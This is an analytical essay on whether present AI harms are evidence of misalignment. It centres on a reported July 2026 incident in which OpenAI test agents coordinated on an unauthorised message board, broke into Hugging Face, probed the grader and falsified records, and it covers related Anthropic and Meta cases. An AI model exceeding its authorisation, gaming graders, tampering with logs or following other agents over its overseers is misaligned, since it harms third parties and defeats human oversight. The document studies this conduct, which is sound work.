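# Whether AI misuse and accidents are warnings about misalignment

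## Misuse, accident and misalignment, and how one can be evidence of another

In AI research, misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against what its developer and user intend, even though it is able to do what they want. Many researchers fear that future systems will be misaligned and too capable for people to correct. Nobody can examine those systems yet, but people can examine the harm from current ones, such as fraud, cyberattacks, lost data, and chatbots whose flattery leads users into danger. Some observers see this harm as an early sign of misalignment, while others see it as a different problem with different parties at fault. Which view is right affects what companies should fix and what governments should regulate.

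Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent (a model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks over many steps) to clear old test files off its servers, and the agent also deletes the customer records. The user may have been careless, giving the agent the password to the live system and keeping no backup. Or the vendor may have sold a faulty tool that could not tell a test folder from a live one. But suppose the firm had told the agent not to touch customer data, and the agent had obeyed a hundred times before. If it deleted the records this time because that was the quickest way to finish, it would look more like a system that disregards instructions than a bad tool. All of these descriptions can be true of the same incident, and such deletions have happened at real companies.

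### What the words mean

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault, a poor setup or a mistaken use of the system. Unlike these events, misalignment is a disposition, which can be present in a system for months without hurting anyone and then cause an event that everybody classifies as an accident. Much confusion comes from treating the three as parallel categories.

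*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes misalignment from misuse by the absence of a user with ill intent. It also distinguishes misalignment from accidents, in which something breaks. A misaligned system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Google DeepMind's safety researchers (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead classifies harms by what the system knew. A system is misaligned when it "knowingly" causes harm against its developer's intent, and it has made a mistake when it did not know. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so that even a learned, instinctive bias counts.

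In the case of the deleted records, Narayanan and Kapoor's test is whether deleting them was a sensible way to meet the agent's actual objective. Shah and colleagues' test is whether the agent had the information that the records were live. An agent that cannot tell live data from test data is incompetent, which is a different problem. An investigator could not settle these questions from the deletion alone, and would need the instructions, the logs and, ideally, a few dozen reruns of the same task.

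Incident statistics are seldom that detailed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, identifies six routes to harm based on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses.

| Mechanism | Meaning | One of Hoffmann's examples |
|---|---|---|
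| Harm by design | A developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people |
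| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge fail to catch the system's errors | Reviewers who went along with voice software that flagged 97% of English-test recordings as suspicious |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in a setting it does not suit | A Starbucks scheduling tool that left staff with erratic hours |

Hoffmann's classification has no row for misalignment. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. Incidents caused by a misaligned system would mostly fall in that same row, alongside ordinary bugs, and it already includes chatbots that threatened users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such chatbot, which told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, as misaligned because it produced outputs that no one intended. The report adds that it is unclear whether such episodes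 foreshadow anything worse. One analyst may therefore class an incident as AI failure and another as misalignment, and counting incidents will not settle the dispute as long as the categories stay like this.

Intent is blurry too. Hoffmann treats it as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and assumes that doubtful cases were unintentional. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to the whole contrast. He argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better and "misuse" suggests a villain, when the likelier culprit is an ordinary organisation that accepted a visible risk for its own gain. This is a fair warning about tone, but "accident" is still a usable word, because it means harm without intent, and somebody may still be at fault for that harm. One reply to Krueger pointed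 out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame.

### Ngo's proposal to drop the line

Richard Ngo would go further than Krueger and drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment altogether. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a short talk drawing on research at OpenAI, starts from the shift from tools to agents. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) People used to misuse a tool by operating it themselves, but they will misuse an agent by giving it a task to carry out on its own. After that first instruction, events look much the same as if the agent had acted unprompted.

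Ngo adds a technical reason, which is that much of the work on misuse and misalignment is shared. A company needs much the same machinery to watch users for bad requests as to watch its models for bad actions. Looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted in a model, resembles looking for a model that behaves well until some condition is met and then misbehaves. Jailbreaking, or wording an input to get a model past its safeguards, resembles one AI sending another a message that triggers bad behaviour. Ngo also gives a political reason, that each category lumps together threats that call for opposite policies. People who worry about terrorists with bioweapons have reason to oppose releasing powerful models openly, but those who worry about states with bioweapons may have reason to support it, since the states will have the models anyway and everyone else needs them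 for defence. Similarly, a misaligned model on a lone server is a very different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. Ngo proposes using the category of "misaligned coalition" instead, meaning a group of humans and AIs that attempts to grab power illegitimately. Defenders would mostly not need to know who inside the coalition was in charge.

This is attractive to someone designing defences, and even Shah and colleagues, who keep misuse and misalignment as separate categories, say that they overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of a company. But the distinction is useful in ways that the idea of a coalition is not, including for choosing remedies. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues would vet users, restrict access and secure the model against theft. Against misalignment, where the motive is in the model and banning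 an account does nothing, they would change how developers train the model and, in case that fails, treat it as an untrusted insider.

Reducing misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse, a trade-off that people miss when they treat the two as one category. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what its operator wants will also do what a malicious operator wants.

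For the present question, the larger loss from Ngo's proposal to stop dwelling on the first step is the loss of evidence about the AI itself. If a thief orders an agent to steal passwords and it does, the theft shows little about what the agent would do without being told to. The same theft would show a great deal if nobody had ordered it. Newcomers also need the distinction for a simpler reason, given in another reply to Krueger. People who hear of an AI catastrophe tend to picture a human villain behind it, however often they are told otherwise.

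### How much one incident can prove

An incident supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Dividing the one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the incident is no evidence either way. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, is simplest in odds:

odds after the incident = odds before × likelihood ratio

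Suppose someone gives a 20% probability, or odds of 0.25, to the hypothesis that advanced AI systems, built by something like today's methods, will tend to pursue goals nobody gave them. An incident then occurs which this person thought 60% likely within the year if the hypothesis was true and 20% likely if it was false. The ratio of those two chances is 3, so the odds triple to 0.75 and the probability rises to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, about 43%. If the chances had instead been 60% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.2, the odds would rise to 0.30, and the probability would rise to only about 23%, even if the incident cost as much money and got as much press coverage.

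Under the same rule, the absence of an incident is also evidence. If the first incident had not occurred, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or 0.5, and the probability would have dropped to about 11%. Anyone who would have counted the incident as a warning therefore has to count a year without it as some reassurance.

Most arguments about particular incidents are about the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the same thing if the hypothesis is false. Fraudsters will use any tool that writes fluent letters, whatever its tendencies, so fraud has a ratio close to 1. An agent that deletes data because it misread a folder name is also about as likely whether or not the hypothesis is true. It is harder, though not impossible, to find an innocent explanation for an agent that deletes data despite a clear order not to, when it could have obeyed, and then reports that all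 was well. But with enough people using AI systems, at least one alarming transcript will turn up whichever hypothesis is true, so the rate of the behaviour per thousand comparable tasks is more informative than a single occurrence.

Counting reports is misleading in a similar way. Ten independent incidents with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 6.2, which would raise the probability from 20% to about 61%. Ten reports of one fault would raise it only to about 23%, because after the first report, the other nine are to be expected under either hypothesis. Editors at the AI Incident Database allow for this by filing news reports of the same event under a single incident. They use a separate term, "variant", for a distinct incident with the same system and much the same causes and harm. If ten customers lose their records to one bug in one product, the losses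 are variants. They show that the bug is common, but not that ten systems have bad tendencies. The same behaviour in ten models from ten developers would be much better evidence, though still weaker than ten independent incidents, because developers share methods and data.

The database depends on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents whatever grabs attention. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, finds that some uncertainty in such reports is unavoidable. A reader therefore learns only that a story appeared. If reporters are looking for rogue machines, they will find candidates in either world, and the ratio moves back towards 1.

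Weak evidence for a claim does not make the claim improbable. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies bearing on loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably stop or correct an AI system. Their verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that there is supporting evidence but it has serious limits, chiefly that results from artificial settings may not carry over to real use. They state explicitly that the verdict does not mean loss of control is unlikely.

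### Capability, propensity and failed safeguards

An AI system can do serious harm of its own accord only when three conditions are met. It must have the capability, which is what it can do if it tries or if someone directs it to. It must also have the propensity, which is what it tends to do when nobody directs it to. Finally, the safeguards that should have stopped it, namely permissions, monitors, backups and human approvals, must fail.

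Several groups have arrived at roughly this split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sufficient capabilities, harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts the facts in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* into means, motive and opportunity. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as CSET summarises it, requires developers to consider a model's propensities and "affordances" (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured motive, capability and skill at evading a monitor, then multiplied the three into a single score, so that a value near zero on any one pulls the score down. Across 13 models, capability alone did not explain the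 differences in risk.

Propensity is the least familiar of the three, and developers have measured it least. Unlike capability, it can be too high as well as too low. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. A system that is too reckless or too cautious chooses badly, and the best results lie in a range between the two. Similarly, an agent on a company's servers may be so ready to act that it deletes things it shouldn't, or so hesitant that it asks permission for every file and people don't use it.

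Suppose, for simplicity, that the three factors are independent and that someone puts them at 50% for capability, 20% for propensity and 50% for failed safeguards. The risk is their product, 5%. If a gang then uses an AI system in a cyberattack that leaves no doubt about capability, that factor rises to 100% and the risk doubles to 10%, while propensity stays at 20%. A misuse case can therefore raise the overall risk estimate without being evidence of misalignment. Commentators who call such a case a warning and critics who disagree are often talking about different factors.

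Misuse is mainly evidence about capability and about the safeguards that should keep bad users out. It is evidence about propensity only when the agent goes beyond what the criminal asked for. Accidents are mainly evidence about safeguards, such as who granted the permissions, whether a backup existed, and whether anything paused the agent before it did something irreversible. They can also be evidence against capability, since a system that botches a simple clean-up is unlikely to be able to carry out a long, secret plan. An accident is evidence about propensity only if the agent could have followed its instructions and did not. Unprompted behaviour in chatbots, such as flattery that no user requested, is almost by definition evidence about propensity, but it reveals little about whether the system could defeat anyone's controls.

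Laboratory tests can probe propensity more directly, because the experimenter decides what the model is told and can repeat the test. But they are less realistic, and none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded scored highly on carrying over to the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that results on precursors, such as resistance to shutdown, are evidence about components, not evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control.

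### Good evidence and persuasive evidence

People may overlook strong evidence of misalignment or react to weak evidence. A chatbot's lurid threat may lead to a parliamentary hearing even if its likelihood ratio is barely above 1. An entry in a company's logs showing that an agent quietly switched off a check it had orders to leave alone may have a high ratio, yet go unread. People who hope for a "warning shot", a harmful event short of catastrophe that gives people reason to act against a larger danger, need an event that is good evidence and is also treated as evidence. The think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) observes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse and less aware of misalignment. Their response to a harm with a human culprit may well leave misalignment unaddressed.

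Three positions divide the debate.

- **Early evidence.** Today's harms, or a good share of them, already show the tendencies that would be catastrophic in more capable systems; CSIS says something close to this about staged laboratory tests, which it wants people to treat as early warnings about control.
- **People and companies.** The harms come from criminals, careless deployment and weak incentives, and catastrophic misalignment is, in Narayanan and Kapoor's word, "speculative".
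- **Real danger, poor warnings.** Misalignment is a grave threat, but a dangerous system would look so unlike a scam or a botched clean-up that today's harms teach little about it, or teach the wrong lesson.

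## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: did the agents do as they were told?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company didn't know about the intrusion until a week after it ended. All three camps can find support in what happened, because it involved a careless company, agents that went beyond their instructions, and little sign of a long-term plan. The evidence is also unusually good, because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI let outsiders read it.

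### From a hacking test to a break-in

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program and a known weakness in it, which the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that proves it succeeded. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, although the agents could fetch software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network.

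OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking whether other agents had a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By the end of the month, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's longer technical report, the on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

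By the next day the agents had a new board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and it posted them for the others. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. Over the next two days they spread to dozens of servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for other services. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it.

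OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, its agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day led to an investigation, which uncovered the connection to Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

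This chronology alone supports much of what the people-and-companies camp believes, because staff saw warnings and let the run continue, and the company's best monitoring was switched off. But the chronology does not establish what the agents tended to do.

### Three outsiders, six days

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, examined that question in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May and the later attack on its own network. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider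 pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Three people could not read all that in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. This was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was deceptive. The researchers therefore warn that their account may be too favorable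 to the agents, and may also make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. This group was not representative of all the agents, because an agent that has spent four hours on an unauthorised message board has already shown that it is willing to break some rules. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the board.

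Nearly all of the 700 attackers were also copies of one model, and they read the same messages and encouraged one another. They are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 as evidence about AI systems in general.

### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks (30–40%, according to the benchmark's creators) are impossible as set, because the named weakness cannot be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. An agent that had run out of legitimate ideas should have stopped and said so, but these agents rarely gave up.

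In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had taken test answers from Hugging Face's database. METR's team found that the agents had gone into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's grader worked. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent most of their later effort making it look as if they had solved the task.

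The team had its AI tools tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the tags in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
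| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the tools had to choose one main reason for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI's July account therefore had some basis but the wrong emphasis. Its August account, which is closer to METR's, still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the flag and kept going because of what they believed about the grader. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up.

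The difference matters because an agent that steals an answer may still be trying to complete its task, though by bad means, while an agent that already has the answer and attacks a company to learn how its work will be graded is trying to get a good grade. The effort was also pointless here, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, and the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

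The agents also knew they were exceeding their authorisation. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR's team found that agents often said so in their reasoning, and found none that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that was unwilling to harm real infrastructure until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

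Some agents refused, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The second agent had itself found and shared the Hugging Face credentials. Such scruples were inconsistent and seldom changed what an agent went on to do. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

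### "It was asked to do something, and it did it"

That was the view of Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, argued something similar in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*. Buckley compared the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball when somebody has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park down the road, the dog will go there, and its owner has underestimated how literally it takes the job. On this view, the failure was human because people set a test that measured success by reaching an objective, relaxed the usual controls, and did not expect the models to be so good at finding another way.

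The writer Cal Newport went further. He argued that systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around network restrictions and break into servers, and the benchmark's creators had already reported that agents often use a weakness other than the assigned one. Newport saw the main issue as OpenAI's sloppiness in its race with its rival Anthropic. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that the break-in did not surprise its staff.

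These three were working from the July disclosures, before METR had published its findings from the transcripts. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the assigned weakness and stated that any other approach would fail. OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its August report, as Forlini points out, so the public has to rely on METR's description.

If that description is right, the agents did not do what they were asked. Many of them wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, whereas Buckley's dog has no idea that the park is. The gate was also shut, though badly, and the agents had to find unknown flaws to get through it. Even Woodward says that the agent's way out was "to cheat", and an agent that does a task as instructed isn't cheating. Newport's precedent, that agents often ignore the weakness they are assigned, makes the July behaviour less surprising,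 but those agents are disregarding an instruction too.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that an order to solve a task had turned into something "clearly unintended", and that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve it. Hobbhahn was happy to call the behaviour "rogue" because it strayed so far from what OpenAI intended, but did not mean that the model had malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn and the sceptics therefore largely agree about malice.

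In one sense, though, the agents did do as they were asked, because their training had rewarded similar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a high score. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a model may learn to raise it in a way its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that this had happened in training. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden piece of software. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which strengthened the behaviour. Attempts to probe out-of-bounds systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

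OpenAI had therefore told the agents to do one thing after rewarding them in training for another, and in July most of the agents on the board did what they had been rewarded for. Buckley is right that this is a human failure. It is also misalignment by both Narayanan and Kapoor's test and Shah and colleagues', because the agents were pursuing a badly chosen objective and knew that OpenAI did not want them to do what they did.

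Although the task was impossible, the agents could have done what OpenAI wanted by reporting that it was broken or simply stopping. Their failure to do so can therefore count as misalignment, even if the term applies only to systems that could have done what people wanted. The agents that left the board show that the models were capable of restraint, but training had apparently given them too little reason to use it. One of OpenAI's remedies is to reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

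### Misaligned without a plot

The agents showed a tendency often called score-seeking. A score-seeking model tries to get a high mark from whatever is grading its current task, regardless of instructions and side effects. It may have no aim beyond that task. Score-seeking differs from scheming, in which a model hides its real aims during training so that it can pursue them later. Many safety researchers have worried most about scheming. People who think of misalignment as scheming may see no hidden agenda in the Hugging Face case and conclude that it was not misalignment.

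A schemer would be very careful about what people could find out, and these agents mostly were not. At least a fifth of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain successful falsifications, all of them small tests. But their stated purpose was to fool the automated grader. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. The researchers caution that their AI-run searches could have missed subtler deception.

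Score-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help other agents. One agreed to end its run early with a very large budget left, reasoning that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway: "Sacrifice rational." Others collected access and credentials with no clear use for them, in the hope that they would help the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when given a tool for it, and believes the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. Pooling effort with strangers and accepting their orders is a different fault from chasing a score, but in July it made the score-chasing far more effective.

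The lack of a plot is somewhat reassuring. A model that cares only about its current task has no reason to sabotage safety research that might constrain it next year, and people will keep catching it if it makes little effort to hide. But the agents went through one barrier after another, including another company's defences, for a score that was worthless outside the test. More capable agents with the same tendency could get through stronger barriers for equally trivial reasons. The tendency may also be hard to train away, because penalising the tricks that graders notice can teach a model to prefer tricks they miss.

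### What OpenAI's production setup changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks out-of-bounds infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The research setup had used short, generic instructions. Replacing these with the surrounding software and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the attack rate more than 100-fold. The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary. OpenAI gives only the relative drop, not the underlying rates, and does not name the model it tested. By 25 July, OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the attack.

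This result helps the case for blaming the company. If different instructions and software nearly eliminate the behaviour, whoever chose to run the tests without them bears much of the responsibility, and an ordinary customer is much safer than OpenAI's own researchers were. The result is also evidence against a fixed drive that no instruction can restrain. OpenAI adds that the automatic reviewer it offers customers would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

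The same result can also support the opposite view. If a model stays within bounds when its standing instructions stress them, it is evidently able to do so. The task's instructions in July already set limits, so the result makes propensity a more plausible explanation for what happened and inability a less plausible one. A hundredfold drop may also be too small given how many agents companies now run. Suppose that 5% of agents would attack outside systems under the research setup and that a company launches 20,000 of them. A hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. Even 10 may be too many, since the main message board in July grew from a single agent's request for help.

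The finding is a good reason to worry less about OpenAI's current products, but a much weaker reason to think better of what the training produced, because the production setup restrains the tendency without removing it. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. It called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training, required monitoring of models' reasoning in more of its research, and began training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Buckley advises some caution about such announcements because they also advertise how powerful a company's models are, but does not think this makes the findings untrue.

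### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and all three happened during hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

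The Claude models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, not because they had broken out. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so at first they had good reason to think that the targets were part of the exercise. Their later behaviour is more informative. CPO Magazine reports that in every case the model eventually realised that it was attacking a real organisation, and that at least one carried on. CyberInsider reports that another stopped of its own accord once it had worked out that its target was unrelated to the test.

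A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw at another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters that the fault was exactly the same as in Anthropic's tests and that no model had escaped from a sandbox, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

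The Anthropic and Meta cases are therefore mostly evidence of one contractor's mistake, and they add less to the case for misalignment than the involvement of three companies might suggest. The Claude model that carried on does suggest misalignment, though the one that stopped is evidence against it. Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 is a poor measure of how prone the models are to attack, because a model with no internet connection could not have attacked anyone. The share of accidentally connected runs that ended in an attack would be more useful.

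In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. A week before that report, as Willison noted, a team that included the same researchers had described an attack by agents on disused wikis. These findings make it harder to treat the July intrusion as a one-off caused by a badly designed test, though they concern only one developer's agents.

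## The case that present-day harms are early evidence of misalignment

People who see today's harms as early signs of misalignment draw four different inferences from them. An incident can show that a behaviour is possible, reveal a cause that will persist in stronger systems, provide further evidence of a worsening trend, or confirm a forecast. Writers often conflate these inferences, but an incident that is excellent evidence for one may be nearly useless for another.

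### Existence proofs

The simplest argument is that a behaviour sceptics called speculative has since occurred. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that has ranked losing control of AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, wrote in *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026) that "arguments that were once theoretical are now being borne out by reality." One well-documented case is enough to refute the belief that AI agents would never attack a company without orders.

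In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander makes the narrower claim that AI systems can knowingly break rules. He wrote in July, before outsiders had read the agents' reasoning, so he relied on an earlier case at Anthropic. The company's Claude Mythos model had come across the answer key to a test on a badly configured machine. Anthropic was trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the text showed the model planning how to hide what it had done. METR has since found that OpenAI's agents also knew they were exceeding their authorisation.

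An existence proof doesn't establish how often a behaviour occurs, and it should change the views only of people who thought the behaviour close to impossible. Someone who expected an attack like July's about once in every million runs can keep that estimate.

### One cause for small and large failures

A single case matters more if its cause is general. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of catastrophe from misaligned AI, on one such cause. His "First Rule of RL" (reinforcement learning) is that a model earns the most reward from an imperfect evaluator by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, and human evaluators are imperfect too. For example, if a model is graded against an answer sheet that may contain errors, stealing the sheet is a safer way to score well than solving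 the problem.

Suppose honest attempts at a training task succeed 5% of the time and a cheat gets past the grader 50% of the time. A model that tries both equally often will get about 91% of its reward from cheating, so training will mostly strengthen the cheating. If the task is impossible, all of its reward will come from cheating. A more capable model will find more cheats, including some that involve other people's computers, so the failures can get worse even if the developer doesn't change the training.

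There is some evidence for this. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, became more common during a training run behind its main July model. In a harmless example from Alexander, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes another case in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI gave an agent a biology task without a working copy of a tool it needed, and that agent also broke out of its container and cheated. Cotra therefore suspects that impossible tasks matter more than the hacking theme of the July test. The investigators could not check this by rerunning the main model on other impossible tasks, because OpenAI had shut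 it down.

Common cause is the best of the four arguments, because it includes a mechanism by which today's failures would lead to worse ones. But it depends on developers not removing the cause, and July's events are poor evidence about that. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training at all. If so, their behaviour cannot show that such training fails. Shlegeris worried that people who fear misalignment would overclaim and then look foolish. But Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026). His opinion is informed, and it covers his own company, although Anthropic could have blamed only its competitor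 OpenAI.

### Cotra's trend

Cotra compares the July attack with the reward hacks that researchers knew of six months or a year earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent spent minutes editing the tests for its own software so that they would pass. In METR's risk report from early 2026, the most ambitious cases lasted hours. In one of them, an agent accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then tried several ways of hacking into METR to restore it. In July, hundreds of agents worked for five days on projects that might have taken weeks to produce any benefit. They also gathered general-purpose resources, such as better internet access, and some risked their own tasks to help the others.

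Cotra concludes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", taking the hacks of six months earlier as the starting point. Cotra thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. Writing at the end of August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be capable of this within six months.

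Cotra compares a typical reward hack from the past with the worst incident found since, which weakens the argument. The worst case gets worse as companies run more agents, even if the agents stay the same. If one run in 100,000 led to something as serious as the July attack, 10,000 runs would give a company about a 10% chance of such an event, and a million runs would make one almost certain. Growth in capability also explains some of the trend, because an agent that loses track of a plan after an hour cannot cheat for five days, however inclined it is to do so. Agents' willingness to take risks for other agents is harder to explain this way, and it is the comparison's best evidence about propensity.

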